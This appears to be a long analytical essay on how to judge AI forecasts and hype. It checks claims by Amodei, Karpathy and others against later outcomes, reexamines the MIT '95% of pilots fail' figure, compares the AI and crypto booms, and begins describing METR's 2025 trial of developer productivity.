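Unlike a statement about an existing product, a forecast can be groundless when made and still come true. Suppose a salesman told the hotel's owner in 2022 that software would soon repair the booking website overnight with nobody watching. The owner would have been right to ask for evidence and to doubt a salesman who had none. But software could do this by 2025, so anyone who concluded that it would never happen was wrong.

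Most hype is about the future, so people have to judge it as a forecast, including when it is supposed to come true. Whether the event happened on time doesn't settle whether the forecaster had good grounds for predicting it. A forecast can come true even if the promoter was exaggerating when he made it and sceptics had good reasons to reject it.

Judgements about AI go out of date unusually fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) tracks the length of the software tasks that the company's models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR, the research organisation that runs the test, normally counts a length as within reach if a model succeeds about half the time, so a model with a twelve-hour score may still fail at a twelve-hour job. In March 2024, a month before White published her verdict on coding tools, the figure for Anthropic's models was about four minutes.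 A year later it was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was twelve hours.

### Seven claims with their dates

The claims in the table come from a seller of AI and from people who doubted what it could do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made his claim in a discussion with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made his at a Council on Foreign Relations event. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025), described a future in which language models disappoint their promoters. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about agents that could do an employee's work.

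| Claim | Who and when | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe I'll go 8% on 'gets gold'" | Christiano, November 2021 | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 |
| "it can't replace an experienced developer" | White, April 2024 | Out of date for writing code, but still largely true of deciding what to build |
| "it's not going to architect a project for you" | White, April 2024 | Out of date |
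| "three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Amodei, March 2025 | Missed its deadline, though the share kept rising |
| In twelve months, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" | Amodei, March 2025 | Untrue for most developers |
| Code assistants "limited to editing and refactoring rather than full-code generation" | deBoer, 2025 | Wrong so far |
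| "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues" | Karpathy, October 2025 | Too slow for coding, undecided for other work |

White's statements are in the present tense and draw on her own tests, so they were fair in April 2024. They mislead only when someone repeats them in 2026 as if nothing had changed. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up fifty percentage points in six months. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and another copy of Claude decides what counts as success. Anthropic also concedes that large gaps remain in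 Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and employers pay experienced developers largely for that judgement.

White took a bigger risk with AI-generated video. She thought it inevitably tended towards the uncanny, and that the technology's limitations made it "unlikely to ever overcome that". Later improvements could prove that prediction wrong, even if she was right about the tools available when she wrote.

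### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's 90% forecast was due to come true between June and September 2025, but he didn't make clear whose code he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research a little over seven months after he spoke, charitably assumes that he meant Anthropic's own. It estimates, partly from private conversations with staff, that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared code, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Including single-use scripts would bring the company's share closer to 90%, but few people would have understood Amodei that way.

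Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked about all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams". Redwood Research is more worried by Amodei's reluctance to admit that the prediction was wrong than by the error, because he has a commercial interest in seeming to have been right.

People who had dismissed the forecast were not much more accurate. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the month before Amodei spoke, Claude was writing only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. If the share was 50% seven months later, Amodei's forecast was 40 points too high, and a forecast of no change would have been too low by at least as much. Anthropic said the share was more than 80% by May 2026. But Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team had said in January that AI was already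 generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026), so either he was exaggerating or Anthropic was counting something else.

The forecast looks worse outside Anthropic. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* points out that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The best substitute is a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers that the toolmaker JetBrains ran between May and July 2026. The developers reported that agents had fully written about 47% of their code the month before, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). Only about 22% relied on agents for more than four-fifths of their code. The answers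 are rough, since people chose from ranges and the average shares for agents, AI assistance and manual work add up to 112%. They are still precise enough to contradict deBoer's picture of assistants limited to editing.

The percentage of code written by AI can also mislead when everyone counts honestly. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber returned to the forecast after a year, expecting to laugh at it. He decided that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines, but that many of them belonged to programs nobody would otherwise have written. Suppose a team would write 1,000 lines in a week without AI. AI's share is 90% if it writes 900 of those lines, but also if the team writes all 1,000 and AI adds 9,000 lines of new programs. AI has taken over most of the team's typing in the first case and none of it in the second. An average across developers,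 like the one from JetBrains, can also be far below AI's share of all lines, because a few heavy users may generate an enormous amount of code.

Amodei's longer-term forecast was that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all code. Because he said "may", no result could have proved the forecast wrong. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and judge whether its design was secure, which Gruber's quotation leaves out.

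### Karpathy's change of mind

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that he used Claude and Codex every day and found them "extremely impressive", but he objected to people calling 2025 the year of agents. He said agents that an employer could treat like an intern "just don't work" because, among other failings, they could not remember what people told them or use a computer well enough. His forecast of a decade was an intuition based on about fifteen years of watching how other people's predictions turned out. He also accused the industry of pretending its models were amazing, and Fortune (2025) quoted him calling them "slop".

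Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and about 80% with agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He still warned programmers to "watch them like a hawk", since agents built on unchecked assumptions and could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. For him, the main benefit was being able to attempt more projects, including ones he had lacked the knowledge for. In a February post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

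The Decoder calls this a complete reversal, which is too strong. Karpathy's October forecast was about an agent that could do an employee's whole job, and an agent can get much better at coding and still be unable to remember last week's instructions. His February post is also hard to reconcile with his October comments. He said in February that the earlier coding agents basically didn't work, but in October he was already impressed by them. The improvement may have been more gradual than he remembers.

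Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also spoke of a "step function improvement" since December, according to the blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). Brockman sells the product, so his claim is weaker evidence. The post itself argues that a 2025 trial that found a slowdown was probably right about the tools its researchers tested, but that newer tools had made its result out of date. But the podcaster Robert Wiblin examined Karpathy's change of mind and other signs of acceleration one by one, and found them less decisive than they first looked.

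### An Olympiad medal

Christiano took AI very seriously, and his 8% was a considered estimate. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for gold. A year later, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026).

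AI has since gone well beyond school contests. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the preceding six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a full year.

These results count against another part of deBoer's scenario, in which language models "cannot reason robustly". He argued that a system that produces statistically likely text has nowhere for reasoning to take place, and he mentioned that ChatGPT had lost at chess to a games console from 1978. Even if a model that proves theorems isn't reasoning, its lack of reasoning no longer predicts what it will fail to do, which is what buyers mostly want to know.

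Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because people and software can check a proof line by line. The hotel's owner has no comparable way to check a new pricing policy, so AI's results in mathematics are weaker evidence of how well it would advise on pricing.

### What the 95% figure measured

In August 2025 the NANDA initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The GenAI Divide*. Sheryl Estrada (2025) reported in *Fortune* its finding that only about 5% of AI pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue growth. People soon shortened this to the claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail. In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Jeremy Kahn (2025) wrote that technology shares fell sharply that week, but noted that the reasons for failure had less to do with the technology itself.

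The figure covered custom AI tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular task, but not ordinary chatbots. As the software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the report's chart, 60 of every 100 companies surveyed had investigated a custom tool, 20 had run a pilot, and 5 had put a tool into use with a sustained, notable effect on productivity or profits. Dividing 5 by 100 gives the famous 5%, but this counts the other 95 companies as failures, although 80 of them had never run a pilot. Goedecke divides by the 60 companies that investigated and gets 8.3%. The success rate of pilots is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

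The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes the same correction, and points out that the NANDA researchers misread their own chart in the same way. It also considers 25% impressive, because a tool had to show a "marked and sustained" effect within six months, and the researchers defined neither word. Christopher Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, quotes the researchers' warning that six months might be too short to judge complex systems. He says a large company can take that long to approve a coffee machine. According to Wiblin's summary, over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT for work.

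Wiblin calls the claim that 95% fail "100% wrong", which is also an exaggeration. Of the 20 companies with pilots, 15 had not met the standard, even though companies that reach a pilot have presumably chosen their more promising ideas. The survey supports the more modest claim that by mid-2025 most companies had not tried a custom AI tool, and most of those that had could not yet show a clear return.

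### Arguments about the sceptics

In *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025), the programmer Thomas Ptacek complained that many sceptics were judging by outdated tools. He said they had tried copying code out of a chatbot some months earlier, while the people getting good results used coding agents. That is a fair criticism of anyone who still relies on White's 2024 tests. But Ptacek wrote in June 2025, and if Karpathy is right about December, the agents he recommended basically didn't work yet. Advice to try the newest model can also be used to dismiss any poor result, because there is always a newer model. A poor result should count until somebody shows that a later tool does better on the same task.

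In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (2024), the journalist Casey Newton distinguishes people who think AI is fake from people who think it is real and dangerous. He argues that sceptics find it comforting to call AI fake because it lets them ignore the dangers. DeBoer accuses the enthusiasts of seeking comfort. He thinks they want AI to free them from boring jobs, illness and death, and he says Newton's air of superiority hides insecurity. Both may be right about some people's feelings, but a comforting belief can be true, so neither has shown that the other side is wrong about AI.

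DeBoer's better argument is his demand for visible change ("Show me"). He says cars had transformed American streets within twenty-five years of becoming a consumer product, and anyone could see it by walking outside. He contrasts this with the Human Genome Project, which experts expected to transform medicine but which had underwhelming consequences. The comparison with cars is harsh on ChatGPT, which was less than three years old when he wrote. Programming has since changed enough to meet his demand, though AI has not visibly changed most streets. He also too readily believes stories that suit him, such as the poorly supported one that Builder.ai's AI was really Indian workers.

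Some critics of AI make the mistake of believing the people selling it. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel called this "criti-hype" in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). A critic who warns that AI is about to put every programmer out of work has accepted the founder's forecast about banks without question and changed only the tone. Vinsel's complaint is a good reason to ask such critics for evidence that doesn't come from the company, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. A critic who had taken Amodei's forecast seriously in March 2025 would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who ignored it.

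Alex Ewerlöf (2026), who has used AI coding tools since their early days and builds products with them, gives the most practical reply to the enthusiasts in *Coding is NOT solved*. He accepts that creating code has become much cheaper, but says that most of the cost of serious software lies in keeping it reliable, secure and maintainable. He says nobody strictly needs to read the code of a personal program, a prototype or a throwaway script, because little depends on them. He also includes AI weapons, because their users want the damage. But in a hospital, a bank or an aircraft, somebody has to answer for mistakes. Nobody can punish an AI, and he thinks people can't take responsibility for code they don't understand.

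Ewerlöf overstates his case when he says that people who think LLMs write decent code don't understand how code works. He also says coding will be one of the last areas that current models take over. Yet he explains their success at coding by saying that programmers can feed error messages back to the model until most of the errors disappear, which is a reason to expect coding to be among the first. His point about responsibility still holds. An AI could write 90% of a bank's code while the bank still needed programmers who understood all of it, and Amodei said something similar about judging whether designs are secure.

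### A date, a measure and a threshold

Much of this arguing is possible because people didn't specify what would settle it. Redwood Research asks AI companies for forecasts with clear criteria, and a fair test needs a date, a measure and a threshold. The claims "coding is solved" and "coding is not solved" have none of these. Amodei gave a date and a threshold but no usable measure. He could have said that by 10 September 2025, Claude would have written at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's main codebase over the previous month. Fortune reported that in January 2026 he made a new forecast that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most or all of software engineering. That forecast falls due by January 2027 and also lacks a measure.

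Probabilities also help because they let people compare forecasters without dismissing either as foolish. One method gives a forecaster one bit of credit for putting twice as much probability as a rival on what happened. Redwood Research interprets Amodei as having been about 65% confident of reaching 90% within six months, which left 35% for a miss. A sceptic who had put 80% on a miss would gain log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. Yudkowsky gains one bit over the Olympiad because he put 16% on the outcome and Christiano put 8%. These amounts are small, so it takes many forecasts to show who is the better judge.

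By this standard, the founder's lunchtime prediction that no bank will employ a programmer in three years is a good one to test, since one programmer at any bank would refute it. A bank deciding whether to hire programmers this year can't wait for the result, so it has to ask what grounds the founder has.

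## Is AI like cryptocurrency?

People who can't check a seller's claims often judge them by how the last boom turned out, and for many critics of AI that boom was cryptocurrency. They remember hearing that blockchains, the shared ledgers that record who owns a cryptocurrency, would transform banking, art and the web. In June 2023 Amy Castor and David Gerard, writers known for their hostile coverage of crypto, called AI "the same grift. And frequently the same grifters." White, who also criticized crypto before AI, says her feelings about the two technologies are "actually pretty similar", but she thinks AI tools are more broadly useful.

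Critics who compare AI to cryptocurrency usually make several claims at once: that the same people promote both, that they use the same sales language, that both use a lot of electricity and computing hardware, that both depend on a constant supply of new money, and that neither is very useful. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a promoter can move from a useless technology to a useful one and keep much the same sales pitch.

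### The same people

Some of the same people and firms are involved in both AI and cryptocurrency. Castor and Gerard point to Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that published a glowing profile of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, and later deleted it. By June 2023 Sequoia had devoted its home page to AI, and Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, had broadened its focus to include AI. Their most important example is Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and is behind Worldcoin, a project that gives people cryptocurrency in return for a scan of their irises.

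Castor and Gerard joke that "half of crypto has been pivoting to AI", but give no count. Reuters' *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026) gives better-documented cases. CoreWeave began mining ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in 2017, stopped a few years later, and went public in 2025 as an AI cloud company worth $23 billion. Applied Digital, formerly Applied Blockchain, and Hut 8 also began as crypto miners and now focus on data centres. Reuters chose these companies because they were notable, so the list doesn't show what share of the crypto industry has moved to AI.

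Even if we knew exactly what share of crypto firms had switched to AI, that would not show that AI is full of former crypto promoters. If half of 500 crypto firms switched and there were then 10,000 AI firms, the former crypto firms would make up only 2.5% of them.

Venture capitalists make their living by moving to whatever seems promising. Sequoia invested early in Apple and Google, so its interest in a technology is weak evidence that the technology is worthless. The overlap between crypto's backers and AI's is a better reason to distrust particular people. Someone who praised Sam Bankman-Fried without checking FTX's accounts may not have checked an AI company's accounts either.

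### Iced tea and wool shoes

Promoters often sell AI and cryptocurrency in similar language, and sometimes pitch the two together. Castor and Gerard quote Jeremy Allaire, the head of the crypto company Circle, as saying that "AI and blockchains are made for each other". The similarity is clearest when companies from other industries adopt the fashionable word and their share price jumps.

In December 2017 the Long Island Iced Tea Corp., which sold bottled drinks, changed its name to Long Blockchain. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Allbirds ditches sneaker business to pivot to AI compute*, it promised the "exploration of and investment in opportunities that leverage the benefits of blockchain technology", and its shares closed up more than 180%. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2021) puts the rise at 500%, perhaps because it measured to a later peak. The company planned to buy bitcoin-mining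 machines, but the plan failed. Nasdaq delisted the company within months. The SEC eventually found that the blockchain business "never became operational", according to Crowdfund Insider's *US SEC Suspends Trading of Iced Tea Company that Pivoted to Blockchain*. Three years after the name change, the SEC ended the registration of the company's stock because the company had stopped filing its accounts, according to Newsday.

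The SEC also brought a case over the announcement, but it was about insider trading. Changing a company's name is not in itself a crime, even if it makes the shares soar. The SEC alleged that Gannon Giguiere bought 35,000 shares within hours of receiving confidential information from a friend, and sold them within two hours of the announcement for a profit of over $160,000. The SEC's *Gannon Giguiere* (2024) reports that he agreed to a $325,000 penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

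Allbirds did something similar with AI. The company made wool sneakers that were once popular in Silicon Valley, and it was worth $4.1 billion when it went public in 2021. In spring 2026 it agreed to sell the shoe business for $39 million. On 15 April it announced that it would become NewBird AI and rent out GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation for AI. It had no history in the field, according to Fortune (2026), but its long-term aim was to be an "AI-native cloud solutions provider".

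Allbirds shares rose 582% in one session and lost most of the gain within weeks, according to *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026). In June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird, and doubled its financing to $100 million. It still had no customers or infrastructure, but its shares jumped more than 50% that morning before falling back.

Smartbird may yet become a real business, which Long Blockchain never did. It hired Nadia Carlsten, who had run the Danish Centre for AI Innovation and launched Denmark's first AI supercomputer there, and it has money to buy chips, which other companies rent out profitably. But investors multiplied its value in an afternoon in April, when it was a failed shoe company that had not yet hired Carlsten. They were responding to a plan, the promise of $50 million in financing and the letters "AI", all of which a company could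 have offered even if AI tools had been useless.

That same week, shares in Myseum, a social media company, rose almost 150% after it added "AI" to its name, Reuters reports. Rebranding around AI doesn't always raise a company's share price. In September 2024 a karaoke business, the Singing Machine Company, said it had bought an AI logistics firm and would become Algorhythm Holdings, and its shares fell more than 37% that month. AlphaTON, a small crypto-linked company, renamed itself Alpha Compute in 2026. Benzinga reported that its shares were down 58% for the year and that the company was worth $7.5 million.

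### Tokens with "AI" in the name

Some sellers combine the two booms by issuing a crypto token and attaching AI to it. In a November 2023 commentary, *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party*, Kathleen Breitman, who co-founded the blockchain Tezos, described three kinds of token to expect. She considered the least offensive to be the kind that buyers can spend on an AI service. She warned that sellers would exploit the coincidence that language models also process "tokens", which are unrelated to crypto tokens.

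Customers seem to gain little from such a token. Suppose the hotel's coding agent costs 100 tokens a month and each token costs a dollar. If speculators push the token up to two dollars, the hotel's bill doubles even though the agent is no better. The hotel could avoid this risk by paying in dollars.

Another kind of token is supposed to reward people for contributing personal data to train a model. Breitman says the idea made no sense when crypto promoters tried it in 2017 and still makes none, since most people's data is already all over the internet. The last kind has no connection with AI except "AI" or "GPT" in its name, and people were already selling these tokens when she wrote.

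Breitman calls the two fields "basically unrelated" and describes cryptocurrency as accounting software. She founded a blockchain, so she has an interest in defending crypto's reputation, but her argument counts against her own industry more than against AI. Sellers of AI-branded tokens are using the appeal of AI because crypto has lost some of its own. A worthless token named after GPT is not evidence about the value of language models.

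Worldcoin is a less simple case because it has a stated purpose related to AI, which is to let people prove online that they are human. That would be useful if AI-generated accounts became impossible to recognise, though it isn't obvious that this requires a cryptocurrency. Breitman calls Worldcoin a gimmick and objects to paying poor people for biometric data, and Castor and Gerard report that it had already created a black market in such data.

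### Electricity and chips

Bitcoin mining and AI both fill warehouses with hot computers, but for different work. Bitcoin's computers compete to find a number that makes the next page of the ledger pass an arbitrary test, which they can do only by repeated guessing. About every ten minutes, a winner adds a page and collects some new bitcoins. If the number of computers doubles, the software makes the test harder, so pages still arrive at the same rate and the network handles no more payments than before.

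White therefore says that AI companies don't intentionally waste electricity the way bitcoin miners do with "millions of useless computations". A defender of bitcoin could object to the word "useless", since the guessing makes it extremely expensive for anyone to rewrite the ledger. Because the security comes from that expense, a miner who found a way to guess with half the electricity would soon face competitors who did the same with twice as many machines. By contrast, AI developers gain from efficiency because a model that needs half the computing power can answer twice as many questions on the same chips.

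That difference doesn't settle whether the answers are worth the electricity. White doubts that a picture of someone with twelve fingers on each hand is much more useful than a bitcoin. Image generators have improved since she wrote, but even a well-drawn picture wastes electricity if nobody wanted it. The comparison with crypto is fair as a complaint about how much electricity AI uses, but it is misleading about what the electricity is used for.

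The shared need for power and hardware also gives crypto miners a legitimate reason to move into AI. CoreWeave could use its GPUs for either crypto mining or AI. Bitcoin miners mostly own specialised machines that can't run AI, but they have large buildings with cooling and, above all, contracts for electricity. Reuters reported that Core Scientific came out of bankruptcy in January 2024 and partnered with CoreWeave to supply infrastructure it had been using to mine bitcoin.

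DarkHorse Technologies is trying to do both cryptocurrency mining and AI. In November 2026 it announced that it had finished installing mining machines at three sites and was preparing others for "superintelligence factories", according to IT Business Net's *DarkHorse Reports Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026). That name is hype. The company does have contracts for about 100 megawatts of power, but only half of that capacity is in operation.

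### How many people use each

White says blockchains are useful to people who don't trust one another or want to evade censorship, though they are slower and more expensive. She also says that much of what they do well is undesirable, such as gambling on token prices and making payments that nobody can reverse. trainplace's *On the AI Future and the Crypto Future* (2026), an anonymous essay by someone who works in the crypto industry, is harsher. It grants that promoters of both technologies make lofty promises and annoy everyone else, but argues that AI found users after GPT-3 and ChatGPT, while crypto never found users in the same way outside speculation.

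Surveys allow a rough check of this if they measure similar things. The Pew Research Center asked members of the same panel of American adults about cryptocurrency in January (Faverio 2026, *About 1 in 5 Americans have used crypto*) and about AI in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The US Federal Reserve asked about both in its own survey, which it describes in *Banking* (2026) and *Employment and Job Quality*. The FRED Blog, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses another survey, which asks workers about AI every quarter.

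| What people said they did | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in, traded or used crypto | Ever, as of January 2026 | 19% of adults | Faverio |
| Use AI chatbots | February 2026 | About half of adults | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use AI chatbots daily | February 2026 | About a quarter of adults | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Held or used crypto for any purpose | Previous year, 2025 | 10% of adults | Federal Reserve |
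| Paid or sent money with crypto | Previous year, 2025 | 2% of adults | Federal Reserve |
| Used generative AI in their job | Previous month, 2025 | A quarter of workers | Federal Reserve |
| Used generative AI for work | Previous week, spring 2026 | 39.2% of employed people aged 18 to 64 | The FRED Blog |

The Pew figures aren't directly comparable, and the difference makes crypto look more popular relative to chatbots. The 19% for crypto includes anyone who ever bought even a little bitcoin, while the chatbot figure covers only current users. Crypto's share rose to 19% from 16% in 2021, while the share of employed adults in the quarterly survey who had used generative AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% in less than two years.

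The Federal Reserve's figures need more adjustment, because one is a share of workers and the other is a share of all adults. About six in ten American adults have a job, so the quarter of workers who used generative AI at work are about 15% of adults. The closest monthly figure for crypto is from a 2024 payments study that the Federal Reserve cites, which found that 0.3% of adults had paid with cryptocurrency in the past month. On these figures, about fifty times as many people used generative AI at work as paid with crypto. The studies used different questions in different years, so the true ratio could easily be thirty or eighty, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

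Owners of bitcoin can fairly say that holding it is a way of using it, as it is with gold. Counting holders raises the share of adults who used crypto over a year to 10%, but most of that use is investment. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 9% of adults had bought or held crypto as an investment, and most investors hope to sell to someone at a higher price. People who ask a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office get any benefit straight away, and that benefit doesn't depend on whether anyone else wants a chatbot next year.

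American averages may also understate how useful crypto is to people who need it more. Among American adults without a bank account, 6% had used it for payments, three times the overall rate. The trainplace essay accepts that crypto has valid uses in countries with high inflation, but adds that El Salvador's attempt to make bitcoin a national currency failed. Crypto also makes it easy to send money beyond a bank's reach, but that money can be hard to recover. Of people who suffered fraud involving crypto, 65% lost money they never got back, compared with 31% for debit cards, which supports White's doubts about irreversible payments.

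Widespread use doesn't prove that AI is useful, since many people also play slot machines. But 81% of those who had used generative AI told the Federal Reserve that it saved them time. In the Pew survey, three in ten adults said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said that chatbots hurt it. These are impressions and could be mistaken, but the Pew respondents were not generally fans of AI. Forty percent expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, and far fewer expected a positive one.

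Christina Wodtke is a designer and author who has worked on the web since its early days. In a July 2025 post quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025), she says that the people who built the early web "gave blockchain the sniff test and walked away" and dismissed NFTs, but are now coding with AI as excitedly as beginners. She sees the same bad actors and inflated claims as in earlier booms, and calls the behaviour gross but normal.

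Her evidence is anecdotal, and web veterans who tried AI and were unimpressed had less reason to post about it. People who adopted one great technology early may also be too ready to see another. But the veterans who are excited about AI had every chance to get excited about blockchains and didn't, so a general weakness for novelty can't explain their excitement. They could also write programs with the AI tools and see whether the programs ran, so they didn't have to rely on a promoter's word.

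Castor and Gerard concede part of this, saying that the technology "is interesting and does things" and that code from GitHub Copilot "frequently works!", though they warn about its security holes and copyright problems. A reader who uses AI to analyse images at work objected under their post that AI is overhyped but does useful things, whereas anything built on a blockchain would run better without one. The reader is too sweeping about blockchains but right about where the comparison is weakest. Castor and Gerard mainly criticise human gullibility, which would be just as much of a problem if the technology worked.

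### Where the money comes from

The owner of a token that earns nothing can profit only by selling it for more than they paid. If ten people trade such a token among themselves, their gains and losses add up to zero, and after fees the group has lost money. They can all profit only if an eleventh person buys in. This is what critics usually mean when they say that crypto depends on new money, though some tokens entitle the holder to a share of fees or to a service.

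AI companies are very different from cryptocurrency tokens because they sell something to customers. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* reports on an Amsterdam company that rents out computing power for AI. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost seven times that of a year earlier, and it reported adjusted earnings of $465.8 million.

Those earnings don't account for interest, tax or the falling value of equipment. A company that buys huge numbers of chips, often with borrowed money, can't leave those costs out for long. If a start-up pays for computing power out of its latest round of investment, the supplier's income also depends on investors staying keen, even though the supplier did real work for it.

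The trainplace essay describes crypto companies that offer generous interest on stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth a dollar, and cover the losses with venture capital to attract users. An AI company that sells subscriptions below cost does much the same. Both strategies depend on customers staying when they have to pay full price. AI companies have a better chance of keeping them, because their customers want the service for its own sake, but a programmer who is happy to pay $20 a month for an agent may not be willing to pay $200.

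### What a bubble leaves behind

In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) divides tech bubbles into those that leave something useful behind when the money runs out and those that leave nothing. His example of the useful kind is the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors poured money into almost any company with a website. In his summary of the column, he calls the crash a tragedy that drained pension funds, but it also left cheap servers and many people who knew how to build websites. In Loose Wire Blog's *Bubblenomics* (2023), a writer who lived through the same years agrees that what remained became the foundation for the next wave of innovation.

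Two years later, in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow gave the example of WorldCom, an American telecoms company that left useful cable behind. It raised billions fraudulently and laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. It collapsed in 2002, and its investors lost money. Much of the cable lay unused until other companies put it to work, and Doctorow now gets fast internet at home because AT&T brought some of it into use. He doesn't think this excuses the fraud, and says the world would be better if it had never happened.

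He expects little from crypto, perhaps some programmers with a subsidised education in cryptography, along with "bad Austrian economics and worse monkey JPEGs". He expects much more from AI: cheap GPUs, many people who understand applied statistics, and open models that anyone can run. He once used one of these models, OpenAI's Whisper, to search about thirty hours of podcasts for a quotation he half remembered. It transcribed them on his laptop without the fan turning on, and he can keep using it if OpenAI fails.

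His verdict on crypto is a little unfair, because some of what it left behind is already in use. CoreWeave's first GPUs and Core Scientific's sites came from the crypto boom, and both companies went on to supply AI. But his hopes for cheap AI hardware may be too high. Fibre can sit in the ground for years and still carry traffic, and the expensive part was digging the trench. A GPU left in a bankrupt company's warehouse for five years will have to compete with much better chips. The buildings, power lines and published models will last longer, though a model that nobody updates also becomes less useful over time.

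Doctorow also sees a harm that has no good equivalent in the dot-com crash. He expects employers to replace skilled workers with large AI models that later shut down because nobody can afford to run them, by which time the people who knew how to do the work will have gone. This depends on the models becoming unaffordable, which open models make less likely for simpler jobs. Even so, a hospital that had retrained its only experienced coders for other work would find it hard to get them back.

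The dot-com boom is a better comparison for AI than crypto is, because it combined absurd promotion and fraud with a technology that people actually used. But choosing it in hindsight flatters AI. People remember the web because it succeeded, and nobody knew in 1999 which of its companies would survive.

### Who gets paid back

WorldCom's shareholders got nothing from the fibre that now serves Doctorow's house. AI investors could also lose money, even without fraud. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre whose chips are worth using for five years. It has to earn $2 billion a year after running costs to get its money back. If competitors build so many data centres that rents fall and it earns only $1.5 billion a year, its investors lose $2.5 billion, even though customers may like the service more because it is cheaper.

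Crypto has shown that the reverse can happen too, as people who bought bitcoin early and sold at the right time made fortunes even though few Americans spend it. Wodtke admits in passing that the web veterans who ignored crypto are "not rich now". The share price of Strategy, a software company that became mainly a holder of bitcoin, has also had little to do with how many people use bitcoin for shopping. It rose by more than 300% in both 2023 and 2024, according to Reuters, but by April 2026 it was over 70% below its peak.

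## Do programmers know how much AI tools help them?

The web veterans who are excited about AI can run a program and see that it works, but they can't see how long it would have taken to write without AI. Most research on coding tools has the same difficulty. Surveys of developers' satisfaction are the most common way to measure their productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found that they often report positive effects, especially when they rely on developers' perceptions rather than objective measures. The studies are also hard to compare, because they use 187 different indicators of productivity in total and a typical study uses only five.

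Surveys are enough to measure how much AI tools help developers if developers judge their own speed accurately. To test whether they do, researchers have to ask developers how much AI helped and also measure the same work. The research organisation METR did this in a 2025 trial and found that developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers completed 246 real tasks that they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Each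 task took about two hours.

For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether to allow or forbid generative AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Developers recorded their screens, submitted their work for the project's usual review, and reported the time they had spent, including time on any corrections the reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they didn't earn more by rushing.

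Because the developers defined each task before the coin toss, AI couldn't make them look productive just by increasing the amount of code.

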